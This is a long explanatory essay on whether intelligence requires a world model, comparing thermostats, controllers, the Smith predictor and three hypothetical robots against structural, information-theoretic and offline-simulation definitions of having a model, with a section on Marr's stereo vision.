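# Whether intelligence requires a model of the world, and what it means for a system to have one

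## The question and an example to test it on

In the broadest sense, a model is something whose parts or states correspond to those of another thing. A street map is a model of a town, and a wooden hull in a test tank is a model of a ship. Many psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers think that animals, people and capable machines have internal models of their surroundings, and that these models explain much of their intelligent behaviour. Others disagree. The roboticist Rodney Brooks denied that robots need such models, and built robots to support his view.

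The disagreement combines two questions, whether a system must have a model of the world to act intelligently and what would make it true that a system has one. People mostly argue about the first, but the answer depends on what they count as having a model. If every inner state that varies with something outside counts, then a toilet cistern has a model, because its float rises with the water. Very few systems have one if the word is reserved for machinery that can work out the future in detail. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani grants that the need for an internal model seems intuitive and notes that some researchers believe mathematics has proved it, but objects that the proofs rest on a definition so loose that it covers systems nobody would say use a model.

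### Craik's proposal

Later writers usually trace the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) began from the fact that thought can predict events. To find out whether a bridge will bear a train, an engineer can represent the bridge and its load in numbers or other symbols, reason from those symbols to further ones, and turn the result back into a claim about the bridge. Craik called these steps translation, inference and retranslation. They lead to much the same result as building the bridge and sending a train across it.

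Machines can do this too. Craik's favourite example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that adds oscillations of various frequencies, so that their sum follows the water level at a given place. Craik considered it a model, though it looks nothing like the sea, because it has "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". He meant only that the device works in the same way as the tide in the respects that matter at the time. In other respects it will fail to match.

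A model is useful because it is cheaper, quicker or handier than the original. Shipbuilders, for example, designed the liner *Queen Mary* with the help of a model in a tank. Craik suggested that brains gain a similar advantage by modelling the world. In his account, the sense organs turn outside events into patterns of neural activity, these patterns interact and excite others, and the outcome drives the muscles. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, settle on the best, and react to a situation before it arises.

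Importantly, Craik included the organism's *own possible actions* in the model. The tide predictor forecasts what the sea will do regardless of what anyone decides, while Craik's organism can also work out what would happen if it jumped or waited. Both models run offline, meaning they work out what would happen while disconnected from the things they represent, before the tide comes in or the animal jumps.

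Craik offered all this as a hypothesis, and conceded that a mind may not work only in this way. He supported it by arguing that modelling is one method that works, and the only such method familiar from the physical sciences. He thought an organism with a model would cope better, in a "fuller, safer, and more competent manner". His argument does not establish the much stronger claim that nothing could act intelligently without a model.

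### How things are, and what follows from what

The standard example on the other side is the room thermostat. It is a feedback controller, which means that it repeatedly measures the quantity it has to keep steady, compares the measurement with a target, and acts on the difference. A simple thermostat might turn the heating on when its sensor falls to 20 degrees and off when the sensor reaches 21. Sunshine through the window, an open door and a roomful of guests are all disturbances, meaning outside influences that push the temperature away from the target. The thermostat has no sensor for any of them, but it can still correct for them because each one changes the temperature, and the switch responds to the temperature regardless of the cause. It also contains no figure for the size of the room or the power of the heater, and no forecast of the evening. The designer had to understand that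 heaters warm rooms, but the device only needs its switch to be the right way round.

A candle placed beside the thermostat shows how little there is inside the device. If the candle keeps the sensor five degrees warmer than the rest of the room, the sensor will still move between 20 and 21 degrees, but the room will cool until it moves between 15 and 16, and nothing in the device will detect the error.

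In the broadest sense of the word, the thermostat still contains a model, because the state of its sensor corresponds to a temperature. But a wall thermometer has the same correspondence and can't keep a room warm. The thermostat does that with its switching rule, and it is hard to say what in the room that rule could be a model of.

The sensor reading is a very simple state estimate, a record inside a system of how things are now. A transition model instead gives what will follow from a state and an action. A photograph of a chessboard in the middle of a game records where the pieces stand, but not how they move, which is in the rule book. Someone planning three moves ahead needs both the current position and the rules.

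Writers on AI often use the phrase "world model" without separating the two. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists some of what goes under the name: predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators. Some people even extend it to a policy, the rule that gives an agent's action for each situation, on the ground that a good policy contains a model implicitly. The mathematics keeps things apart better than the vocabulary does. In the framework that Zhu uses, the transition model is a probability distribution,

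p(next state | present state, action),

and the state estimate is a different one,

p(present state | everything observed and done so far).

State estimates and transition models are distinct, but engineers often use a transition model to get a good state estimate. The method, called filtering, alternates between prediction and correction. For example, a robot estimates that it is three metres from a wall, then rolls one metre towards it. The prediction step applies the transition model to the old estimate and the latest action, which gives two metres. Then the distance sensor reads 2.2 metres. The correction step uses Bayes' rule to combine the prediction with the reading, and the new estimate falls between 2 and 2.2, closer to whichever is more reliable. When the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian, this is the Kalman filter, and the calculation is exact. So a system that seems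 only to record how things are may be using a small transition model to produce that record. But some state estimates involve no filter, such as a single reading from a distance sensor.

Systems also differ in how they get from an estimate to an action. In one classical problem, with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, the best possible controller multiplies the estimated state by numbers that an engineer can calculate beforehand. The filter that supplies the estimate contains a transition model, but the controller never simulates an action before taking it. In what Zhu calls model-based reinforcement learning, an agent runs candidate actions through a predictive model and compares the simulated results. A model-free learner instead adjusts its policy, or its estimates of how much reward to expect, directly from experience. Zhu thinks an explicit model of the dynamics can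 help an agent find a good policy but is not always necessary.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Whether intelligence requires a model of the world also depends on what "intelligence" means. One common meaning is success across many tasks. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for features that recur in other people's definitions and combined them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition, learning and understanding count because they help an agent succeed, and a model of the world would count for the same reason if it helps. In a longer paper that year, *Universal Intelligence*, they added that a definition should not tie intelligence to particular senses, goals or hardware.

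Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, also defines intelligence by behaviour alone. A system is intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, appropriate across varied circumstances, responsive to change, directed at goals and shaped by past experience. Whether such behaviour requires internal representations is a separate question, which Coelho Mollo answers with a partial yes. Internal representations are inner states that carry information about outside things or stand in for them, and that the system uses for that reason. The most general and flexible intelligence plausibly requires representations that the system can store, reuse and recombine. Navigation may require only something like a map, and more limited kinds of intelligence may need even less.

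In the other sense, intelligence is a particular way of achieving that success. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because they process information differently. His example is a machine that looks up its replies in a gigantic table containing a sensible reply to every possible input. In conversation it would be indistinguishable from a person, but Block thinks it clearly has no intelligence.

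This has not persuaded everyone. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Coelho Mollo objects that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that a working characterisation of intelligence need not get such a contrived case right. That seems fair if the aim is to decide which existing animals and machines are intelligent. It is a weaker answer to Block, who wanted to know what intelligence *is*, because an impossible machine may still be a perfectly good test case for that question.

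Even if Block is right, it does not follow that intelligence requires a model. He argues that some kinds of processing disqualify a system, but he allows for Martians whose psychological mechanisms are very unlike human ones, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument would show that intelligence requires a model only if the definition of intelligence included models, or something close to them.

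After comparing six existing definitions, Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions. On this definition, a system that predicts nothing is not intelligent, however well it does, so "intelligence needs a model" is almost true by definition. It is not quite so because a system might predict from a bare list of what has followed what, which many people would not call a model. Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in holding that a definition of this sort cannot be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory, and judges the candidates by their similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Someone could accept Chen's definition on those grounds, but the claim that intelligence needs a model would then rest on the meaning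 of a word, and no experiment could overturn it. If intelligence instead means success over many tasks, the answer could still be yes or no, and evidence bears on it.

### Three robots

Picture three wheeled robots with identical motors. Each has to cross a furnished room without hitting anything and come out at the far door.

Robot A has two distance sensors, one facing left and one facing right. It rolls forward and turns away from whichever side gives the shorter reading. It stores nothing from one moment to the next.

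Robot B has a camera. From the images it computes a three-dimensional layout of the surfaces around it, a job known as scene reconstruction, and stores the result: a table leg 1.2 metres ahead and a little to the left, a wall at three metres, and so on. A fixed rule then steers it towards the widest gap in the layout. Robot B therefore has a state estimate, and a much richer one than the thermostat's. It has no transition model. Nothing in it gives what the layout will be after another half-metre of travel, and when it has rolled that half-metre it computes a new layout from new images. (Plenty of real mapping systems carry the old layout forward with a rule about their own motion, as a filter does. Robot B, by stipulation, does not.)

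Robot C has the same camera and the same layout, plus a rule for how the layout will change with each move. For example, if the robot rolls half a metre forward, everything ahead comes half a metre nearer, and if it turns left, everything swings to the right. Before it moves, Robot C applies this rule to the stored layout for each of several possible routes, rejects the routes that end in a collision or a dead end, and drives the best of the rest. It stays still while it plans and uses no new input from the camera.

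If a sofa and two armchairs are pushed together to form a pocket that opens towards the robots, Robot A may well drive in and spend a long time turning from one armchair to the other. Robot B's behaviour depends on how its designer wrote the steering rule, since the pocket might look like the widest gap. If Robot C's layout includes the back of the pocket, Robot C tests a route through the pocket on the layout, finds it blocked and drives around. In a room with one pillar, all three might do equally well, and a designer could keep adding rules to Robot A or Robot B until it matched Robot C in any given set of rooms. An observer who only watches the robots drive therefore cannot safely conclude what each one has inside.

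Most people would deny that Robot A has a model of the room, even though its readings correspond to distances just as the thermostat's sensor corresponds to a temperature. Most would say that Robot C, which does what Craik described, including trying out its own possible actions, does have one.

They differ on Robot B. If the chair stands between the table and the wall, its stored position lies between theirs, which is much like the similarity of relations Craik asked for. Zhu defines a world model as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making, and this includes Robot B if it learned how to build its layouts. But Craik also wanted a *working* model, one that runs as the real process runs, and Robot B's layout stays fixed until the next one replaces it. Thobani asks for predictions that represent things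 in the outside system and that the agent can use to guide what it does, and Robot B makes no predictions. Some people would go further and say that talk of a model adds nothing, because an account of how Robot B turns numbers from a camera into numbers for its wheels already explains everything it does.

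## What counts as having a model

People can agree completely about Robot B's parts (a camera, a stored layout and a steering rule) and still disagree about which facts about those parts would make it count as having a model. The same dispute arises over the room thermostat, but it is easier to follow there because a thermostat has so few parts.

Some people who think about control believe that a thermostat keeps a room warm without any model, and they would say the same of a car's cruise control. Cruise control measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and adjusts the throttle according to the difference. It does not measure the slope or the headwind, and it follows the same rule whether the car carries one person or five.

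This claim is about what control *requires*, so a model may still help. Suppose a party is about to push a room ten degrees above its target, and the room has a heater but no cooling. A controller that could predict the party might let the room cool by two degrees beforehand. If we measure error as the sum of the squared deviations at one moment before the party and one moment during it, doing nothing gives 0² + 10² = 100, while cooling early gives 2² + 8² = 68. A plain thermostat cannot do this. But it still keeps the room near its target on an ordinary evening, and one such success is enough to refute the claim that every controller needs a model.

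People usually reply that the thermostat must have a model, perhaps an implicit one, or it would not work. Whether they are right depends on how "model" is defined.

### Matching relations

Under the structural definition, a system has a model of something if signals inside the system relate to each other as the corresponding quantities outside do. Engineers use the word this way in model-based control. Their controller diagrams include a block labelled "model", which turns inputs into outputs in nearly the same way as the real process. If opening a steam valve by a tenth warms a tank by three degrees over five minutes, then the block, given the same valve change, produces a number that rises by three over five minutes. An engineer can inspect a controller to find out whether it has such a block.

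A thermostat has no model of the room, although some of its states match temperatures one to one. In many thermostats, the bend of a bimetallic strip (two bonded metals that expand by different amounts) corresponds to the current temperature, and the position of the dial corresponds to the target. But the switching rule, which does the controlling, corresponds to nothing in the room. The rule acts on the room without modeling it, as a hammer acts on a nail.

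One objection is that the word "corresponding" leaves open which quantities should correspond and under what mapping. If an observer may choose the mapping freely, almost anything is a model of almost anything. For example, one could pair the successive states of a rock with the moves of a chess game. Some people conclude that a model exists only in an observer's interpretation. And if one matched quantity is enough, the thermostat has a model, so anyone who excludes it needs to explain why.

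A street map is a model of a town even though it leaves out the lamp posts and may put a bend in the wrong place. Requiring an isomorphism, a one-to-one mapping that preserves the relations among the parts, is therefore too strict. It is more reasonable to require that the mapping preserve some of the relations approximately, but this leaves open how many are enough.

Robot A shows why that decision is awkward. Its left reading is smaller than its right when the nearer obstacle is on the left, so a relation between two signals inside the robot matches a relation between two distances outside it. Taken literally, the structural definition gives Robot A a model with two elements and one relation. Robot B's layout may have thousands of elements, with distances and directions among them. The robots differ enormously, but only in degree, and the definition sets no threshold.

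### Shared information

Other people drop the talk of matching relations and use mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. On this definition a controller has a model of its environment if the two share any mutual information. In symbols,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y.

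Suppose a room's temperature is equally likely to be any whole number of degrees from 16 to 23. Identifying one of these eight temperatures takes 3 bits. An accurate thermometer removes all the uncertainty, so it shares 3 bits of information with the room. Now suppose a heater switch is on from 16 to 19 degrees and off from 20 to 23. Seeing only the switch leaves four possible temperatures, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the switch shares 1 bit with the room. Someone who can see the switch therefore needs only a 2-bit message to learn the exact temperature, instead of a 3-bit one.

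The advantages of the information definition are that it is exact, comes in degrees, and allows for models that are incomplete or partly wrong. It also covers models that make no predictions by themselves. For example, the stored numbers in a computer model of an aircraft produce no predictions until a program or a person uses them, but most people would still call them a model.

Someone who prefers this definition can still accept most of the sceptic's findings about thermostats. A controller can work while sharing very little information with most of its surroundings, and people tend to overestimate how much it needs to share. On this reading, the two sides disagree about what the word "model" means, though they agree about how a thermostat works.

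But mutual information lacks some properties that people expect of a model, such as direction. It is symmetric, meaning that I(X; Y) always equals I(Y; X). If the thermostat is a model of the room because they share one bit of information, then the room is a model of the thermostat to the same extent. By the same reasoning, two thermometers on the same wall are models of each other.

Mutual information also does not depend on order or distance. If someone repaints the thermometer's scale with the eight numbers shuffled, each mark still picks out one temperature, so the thermometer still shares 3 bits with the room. But a higher number no longer means a warmer room. A controller with the original scale can subtract the reading from the target to find how far off the room is, whereas a controller with the shuffled scale first needs a list of what each mark means. Only the structural definition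 captures this loss, which is a good reason to keep it separate from the information definition.

Whether part of a system carries information about something also depends on which cases one compares. A car's cruise control multiplies the speed error by a fixed number, its gain. Across one car's journeys, the gain carries no information about the hills and winds the car meets, because it stays the same while they vary. But engineers choose different gains for different engines, so across all the cars a manufacturer sells, the gain does carry information about the car it belongs to.

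A stricter test could count part of a system as a model only if it shares more information with later states of the surroundings than with the present one. A thermometer in a slowly changing room fails this test, because its reading gives some information about the temperature an hour from now but more about the temperature now. The layout that Robot C computes for the end of its chosen route passes if the robot's rule is accurate. This test comes closer to requiring a transition model.

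### The designer's model

Another argument that the thermostat has a model is based on its designer, who everyone accepts had a model of how heaters warm rooms.

Some argue that this model belongs in any explanation of the thermostat's success. Most ways of wiring a sensor, a switch and a heater together would not keep a room warm, and the designer used reasoning to choose one that does. A person who acts today on a conclusion reached last year is still acting on reasons, and perhaps the thermostat does something similar with its designer's conclusions. In an animal that regulates its body temperature, the working arrangement came from natural selection instead of a designer.

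One objection to this view is that how a device came to exist is separate from how it works. An installed thermostat's behaviour depends on the strip, the contacts and the heater, so any fault will be in those parts, though the designer's notes may help a repairer find it. An identical device that had come together by accident would keep the room just as warm. The same thermostat also works in many rooms that its designer never saw.

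This reply seems right about what the thermostat *contains*. The argument from design does show that thermostats, as a group, have settings suited to heaters and rooms because some process selected them. But an individual thermostat cannot use that fact. If an installer wires it to an air conditioner by mistake, it will cool a room that is already too cold, and it cannot detect the error.

Whether a system has a model can also depend on where its boundary is drawn. Some adaptive controllers compute how a process should respond, compare that with its actual response, and retune themselves when the two differ. With a simpler controller, an engineer may do this by hand at installation. The engineer and controller together then include a model of the process, but the controller alone does not.

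### An output that mirrors an unseen disturbance

So far it has looked as though a simple controller carries no trace of the disturbances it corrects. A small calculation shows otherwise.

A proportional controller sets its output in proportion to the error, instead of just switching on and off. Let p be the measured temperature, r the target and o the output to the heater. Then

o = c(r − p),

where c is the gain. The room follows

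dp/dt = ko + d,

where k is the warming produced by each unit of output and d is the disturbance, in degrees per hour. The controller measures p, and nothing in it measures d.

Take k = 1, c = 4 and a target of 20 degrees. The room is at 20 when someone opens a window that would, on its own, cool it by two degrees an hour, so d = −2. Putting the two equations together gives

dp/dt = 4(20 − p) − 2.

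The temperature stops changing when 4(20 − p) = 2, so p = 19.5. The error, p − r, settles at −0.5, which is d/(kc). It approaches this value exponentially, with the room at about 19.68 degrees after a quarter of an hour and 19.51 after an hour. The output settles at 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is −d/k.

The heater therefore ends up supplying exactly the heat that the window takes away. If someone opens the window further, so that d = −3, the output settles at 3. An engineer could tell how draughty the room was from the heater's power, although the controller has no draught sensor. Similarly, when a driver holds a car straight in a crosswind, the angle of the steering wheel follows a wind that the driver cannot see.

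The output tracks the disturbance while the disturbance is changing, too. With a constant target, the equations give

do/dt = −c(ko + d).

So the output rises while it is too small to cancel the disturbance and falls while it is too large. A simple estimator follows an equation of the same form, moving its estimate towards the true value at a rate proportional to the gap. A higher gain sharpens the contrast between the output and the sensor reading. With c = 40, the output still settles at 2, but the error is only −0.05, which a slightly noisy sensor might not detect.

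The controller has a model of the disturbance under the information definition, because its output and the draught share a great deal of information across evenings with different draughts. The sceptic is right that the controller has no sensor for disturbances, but its output still varies with them.

The structural definition gives a less clear result. Doubling the draught doubles the output, so the mapping preserves order and proportion, but it again matches only one quantity with one other. The room's temperature follows dp/dt = ko + d, and no part of the controller computes this equation. The controller's rule, o = c(r − p), does not describe how rooms behave, since the heat output is four times the temperature shortfall only because the controller makes it so.

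Engineers often add a second term to such a controller, proportional to the running total of past errors. That total keeps changing as long as any error remains, so under a constant draught the system can settle only when the temperature is exactly 20. The proportional term is then zero, and the stored total must supply the whole output of 2. The controller now has an internal quantity, separate from the sensor reading, that has settled at the size needed to cancel the disturbance.

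This is harder to dismiss as a by-product. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes results in control theory that link successful regulation to such internal machinery. The central claim is that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can regulate against a class of outside inputs does so because it contains a model of the system that causes them, and can use that model to generate signals that counteract them. The stored total does produce a counteracting signal, but it contains nothing about windows or weather, and a single number lacks the several related parts that someone might require of a model.

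### Two controllers with the same behaviour

There is a more ambitious argument for implicit models. Baltieri and colleagues note that claims about internal models also appear in cognitive science, especially in Bayesian accounts of agents. A Bayesian controller keeps a probability distribution over possible states of its surroundings, updates it by Bayes' rule as sensor readings arrive, and chooses the output with the lowest expected loss. Such a controller clearly has a model, because the update requires assumptions about how the surroundings change and how reliable the sensors are.

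In the classical problems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, the best possible controller is linear, meaning that it only multiplies signals by fixed numbers, adds them and accumulates them over time. At any moment, one can compute the Bayesian controller's distribution from the linear controller's inner state and current inputs, or the inner state from the distribution. The linear controller already does everything the Bayesian controller does with its information that affects the output. According to this argument, the two are mathematically equivalent, and it is arbitrary to say that one has a model and the other doesn't.

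The heated room provides an example. Let y be a noisy reading of how far the temperature is from its target. Box 1 keeps an estimate x of the true deviation and follows two rules:

dx/dt = ko + L(y − x)

o = −cx.

The term ko is a prediction of what the heater is doing to the room. The term L(y − x) is a correction towards the reading, and L should be larger when the sensor is more reliable. Take k = 1, c = 4 and L = 6. Since the output is always −4 times the estimate, one can eliminate x and get

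do/dt = −10o − 24y.

Box 2 is a circuit built directly from this last equation. It has two constants, 10 and 24, and no separate part for prediction. If the boxes start with the same output and receive the same readings, their outputs will stay identical.

One could say that Box 2 has an implicit model, meaning that a device using that model would behave as Box 2 does. Engineers can use this idea when a controller performs badly. They can ask what kind of process its settings would suit, compare that with the real process, and adjust the settings.

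But it is often unclear *which* model is implicit. With k = 1, the constant 10 is c + L and the constant 24 is c × L, so c = 6 and L = 4 give the same circuit as c = 4 and L = 6. The first pair suits a problem in which the sensor is less reliable and temperature errors matter more compared with heating costs. Because the circuit is the same in both cases, an observer cannot tell from its behaviour which problem it was for. To infer assumptions about the sensor from Box 2, the observer must first determine what Box 2 is meant to achieve.

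The plain proportional controller is even more ambiguous. Suppose its sensor is perfect and the disturbances are random, with no pattern over time. If a squared degree of error is penalized sixteen times as heavily as a squared unit of output, a gain of 4 is optimal for any heater strength k above zero. Under that weighting, we can infer from the gain that the heater warms the room, but not how strongly.

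The equivalence also depends on a Bayesian controller that treats its assumptions as certain. It starts by giving every other value of k a probability of zero, so it never revises k, and it keeps responding the same way even if someone fits a stronger heater. A Bayesian controller that gave other values some probability would learn from the change and respond differently afterwards, and no fixed linear rule could match it. So the argument is sound for the class of problems it covers, but in those problems the controller has nothing to learn about how the room works.

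Does having a model depend on behaviour or on inner organisation? The boxes behave identically as they stand, but differ in what happens when someone changes them. If a noisier sensor calls for L = 3, an engineer changes one number in Box 1 but both constants in Box 2, to 7 and 12. Box 1 also has a term for the heater's effect on the room. With some extra wiring, an engineer could disconnect the sensor and use that term to predict the effect of a different heating schedule. Box 2 has no separate term for the heater's effect, which is already included in the constant 10.

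Ned Block's argument about intelligence also relied on the point that systems with identical behaviour can process information differently. Whether both boxes count as having a model seems to depend on what the word "model" is used to explain. If it only summarises how outputs depend on inputs, both boxes have a model, but the word adds little to the equation. If it is used to explain how the device produces its outputs, or what it will do after damage or rewiring, the inner organisation matters and the boxes differ. The second use is more informative because an engineer can test the resulting claims by opening the box.

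### Using a model and running it offline

Many philosophers think that correspondence, even structural correspondence, is too common to be enough for having a model. A tree's rings correspond, in order, to its past years, but the tree does not use this correspondence. Nicholas Shea and Paweł Gładziejewski, among others, therefore also require that the system's behaviour depend on the correspondence.

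Robot B meets the condition of use because its steering rule works from the relations among stored positions. If someone swapped the stored positions of the table leg and the gap beside it, the robot would steer into the table. A thermometer doesn't meet the condition, since people use the match between its reading and the temperature but the thermometer itself does not. The thermostat meets it for the one quantity it matches, because the bend of the strip opens and closes the contacts. The condition therefore rules out correspondences that the system doesn't use, but it doesn't settle how much structure a model needs.

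The proportional controller is a borderline case. Its output cancels the draught because the two match, so in one sense the match is useful, but no part of the controller uses the output as a guide to the draught. If an engineer added a device that closed the shutters whenever the output stayed above 3, the enlarged system would be using the output in place of a draught sensor, and it would be natural to say that the output stands in for the draught.

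Rick Grush's stricter condition is that the system must be able to run its model offline. Craik's organism does this when it works out what would happen if it jumped. Box 1 would need rewiring before it could do this. Robot C does it when it stands still and tries routes on its stored layout. Robots A and B have nothing to run.

The offline condition fits Craik's proposal well, and it explains why a model might be worth having, since mistakes made offline do no damage. But the condition is narrower than ordinary usage. It would be odd to deny that a street map in a drawer is a model, even though the map can't try out routes by itself. One could say that the map is a model but that it takes a person to run it. Robot B's layout is in much the same position. Another program could try out routes on the layout, but Robot B does not have that program.

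### The definitions applied

The Smith predictor, by comparison, is a controller that undeniably contains a model, which it uses to handle delay. In a shower with a long pipe, a person turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further, and is scalded twenty seconds later. A simple controller can make the same mistake. The Smith predictor avoids it by sending each output to both the real process and a simulated copy, which immediately predicts the temperature that will reach the sensor after the delay. The controller acts on that prediction.

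The device also corrects the copy's predictions. It stores each one for the length of the delay, then compares it with the temperature of the water now reaching the sensor. Suppose the copy predicts 38 degrees for the tap's present setting, its earlier prediction for the water now at the sensor was 35, and the sensor reads 34. The earlier prediction was one degree too high, so the controller subtracts one degree from the new prediction and acts on 37.

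A Smith predictor combines an ordinary feedback controller with a simulated copy of the process it controls, so the device as a whole has a model although the controller inside it does not. The copy shares information with the process, responds to inputs as the process does, and affects what the controller does next. It also predicts the process's response before the sensor registers it. In the standard design, however, the copy always receives the same controller output as the process. The device never tries an output on the copy alone, though a small addition would let it do so.

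In the table, "one quantity" means that a single quantity inside the system matches a single quantity outside it. Some people would count this as a trivial model, while others would not count it as a model at all.

| System | Shares information with its surroundings | Inner relations match outside relations | The system uses the match | Runs offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Yes | One quantity | No | No |
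| Thermostat | Yes | One quantity | Yes, for that quantity | No |
| Smith predictor | Yes | Yes, the response of the process | Yes | Not in the standard design |
| Robot A | Yes | Barely: which side is nearer | Yes, for that relation | No |
| Robot B | Yes | Yes, the layout of surfaces | Yes | No |
| Robot C | Yes | Yes, the layout and how it changes with each move | Yes | Yes |

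## Whether turning sensory data into a three-dimensional scene is already a model

Robot B is the one of the three robots that is hard to classify, because it steers by a detailed layout but predicts nothing. Its camera supplies only brightness values, and the robot takes several steps to work out from them that there is a table leg 1.2 metres away. People who think Robot B has a model usually point to these steps.

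### From two images to a layout

Suppose Robot B's camera has two lenses side by side, 12 centimetres apart, and takes an image through each at the same moment. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the two images. This difference, measured in pixels, is called the disparity.

Let a point lie at a distance Z in front of the left lens and X to the right of it. By similar triangles, the point appears fX/Z pixels to the right of the centre of the left image, where f is the focal length of the lens in pixels. The other lens is further to the right by the baseline B, so in its image the point appears at f(X − B)/Z. Subtracting one from the other gives a disparity of d = fB/Z, or

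Z = fB/d.

With f = 700 pixels, B = 0.12 metres and d = 21 pixels, Z is 84/21 = 4.0 metres. If the robot gets the disparity wrong by one pixel and uses 20, it gets 4.2 metres. The same error matters much less for the table leg at 1.2 metres, which has a disparity of 70 pixels, because it changes the estimated distance by less than two centimetres. The robot can then use the distance to calculate the sideways position. If the leg appears 140 pixels left of centre, it is 140 × 1.2/700 = 0.24 metres to the left.

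All this assumes that the robot can tell which spots in the two images come from the same point. Marr's *Vision* (1982) shows how hard this is. If each image contains four identical dots, there are sixteen ways to pair a dot on the left with a dot on the right. Only four of these pairs are correct, and the robot can't identify them from the dots alone.

David Marr and Tomaso Poggio dealt with this using two facts about the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so a dot in one image should almost always match at most one dot in the other. Surfaces are also mostly smooth, so disparity should change gradually except at the edges of objects. Smoothness helps because nearby points on a surface have similar disparities, so their matches can be added up. If black dots fill 5% of the positions in each image at random, then at the correct disparity every black dot falls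 on its partner, and black dots match in 5% of positions. At a wrong disparity, black dots match only by chance, in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of positions. Over a large enough patch of surface, the correct disparity therefore has about twenty times as many matches.

Robot B still has to turn its distances into a layout. One common way is an occupancy grid, which divides the space in front of the robot into small cells and stores the probability that each cell is occupied. Each cell starts at 0.5. Suppose the stereo calculation places a surface in a cell, and that it does so with probability 0.7 when the cell is occupied and 0.3 when it is empty. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, which raises them from 1 to 2.33 and the probability to 0.7. A second such result raises the odds to 5.44 and the probability to about 0.84. Robot B can combine several pairs of images this way while it stands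 still. After it moves, it discards the grid and starts again from 0.5.

### What the layout adds to the images

Neither image contains a distance. The robot obtains distances only because its designer built in assumptions that hold in most rooms, such as that surfaces are smooth. These assumptions also let the layout include surfaces that aren't in the data. When Marr and Poggio's program processed a pair of images with 5% black dots, it filled in a surface across the blank areas between the dots. Marr describes experiments in which people similarly saw a continuous surface although dots covered only 2% or 3% of it.

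The filling-in can extend to areas with no measurable disparity. In a pair of drawings by Andrew Witkin, two rectangles partly cover a longer one, leaving only its two ends and a piece of its middle visible. The ends have measurable disparities and the middle piece has none of its own, but viewers see it at the same depth as the ends. Marr suggests that some process continues the surface behind whatever covers it.

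A layout can also be wrong in a way that an image can't. Suppose a wall three metres from the robot has wallpaper with vertical stripes three centimetres apart, which repeat every 7 pixels in the images. The wall's true disparity is 28 pixels, but if the robot pairs each stripe with its neighbour, it may get 21 and place the wall at 4.0 metres in the layout. The pixels recorded the light accurately, but the layout is wrong about the wall. Many philosophers take the possibility of such errors as a sign that one thing represents another. More images would not help, because the update treats each report as independent evidence, so ten repetitions of the same mistake would push the probability for the wrong cell above 0.999.

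Unlike Robot B, most mapping robots keep their grids when they move, so a chair stays in the layout after the robot turns away. The rule that carries the old grid forward is a small transition model of the robot's own movement. The usual grid update treats the rest of the room as stationary. If a person stands in a cell for five reports, the estimated probability that the cell is occupied rises to about 0.99. After the person leaves, it takes five equally reliable reports of an empty cell to bring the probability back to 0.5.

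There is a good case for calling the layout a model, because it relies on assumptions about surfaces, fills gaps in the sensory data and can misrepresent the room, and because the robot uses it to steer. It is more like a street map than a thermometer if it also keeps a record of what has gone out of view.

### Marr's three descriptions

Marr thought human vision worked by building descriptions of this kind. He defined seeing as using images to find out what things are present and where they are, so he argued that the brain must be able to represent this information.

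In Marr's account, vision produces three descriptions in sequence. The primal sketch records where brightness changes in the flat image, as edges, blobs and the ends of lines. The 2½-D sketch gives the distance and slant of each visible patch of surface, measured from the viewer. What Marr calls the 3-D model describes an object's shape relative to the object's own axes, for example as a stick figure with a volume attached to each stick. A horse's 3-D model therefore stays the same as the viewer walks round it, even though its 2½-D sketch changes.

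Marr drew part of his inspiration from a lecture by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington about patients with damage to the parietal lobes. Patients with damage on the right side could recognise a water pail from the side, but when they saw it from above they denied that it could be one. Many with damage on the left could not name an object or say what it was for, but they could show that they had grasped its shape, even from an odd angle. Marr concluded that vision alone can determine an object's shape, without any knowledge of what the object is.

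Robot B's layout corresponds roughly to the 2½-D sketch, since it covers visible surfaces and is centred on the robot. It is not yet a model in Marr's sense, which is a description that does not depend on the viewpoint. But Marr's 3-D models, like the sketch, don't represent what will happen next. His stick figure of a horse, for example, includes the length of its legs but not where the horse will be in a second.

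The last of the three descriptions has also met more objections than the others. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of *Vision*, Shimon Ullman writes that later studies challenged the central role of viewpoint-free models in recognition, and that computer vision turned instead to comparing an object's possible appearances. Ullman thinks people use both. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many objects do not divide naturally into simple parts, and describes an alternative in which the visual system works out how the present view differs from a stored one, for example by a rotation, and reverses the difference. These doubts concern how people recognise objects, and they leave open whether people recover the distance and slant of surfaces, as Robot B does.

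### Is there a scene inside, or just numbers?

Someone who accepts every step so far can still say that Robot B has a state estimate rather than a model. If a ball is rolling across the floor, the layout gives the ball's current position but no information for predicting that it will reach the robot's path in two seconds. On this view, the robot has turned one record of the present into a more convenient one.

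A more radical doubt is whether anything inside the robot is three-dimensional. A computer stores the grid as one long row of numbers. People see a room when they view the row with the right software, and perhaps "scene" is only their name for the numbers.

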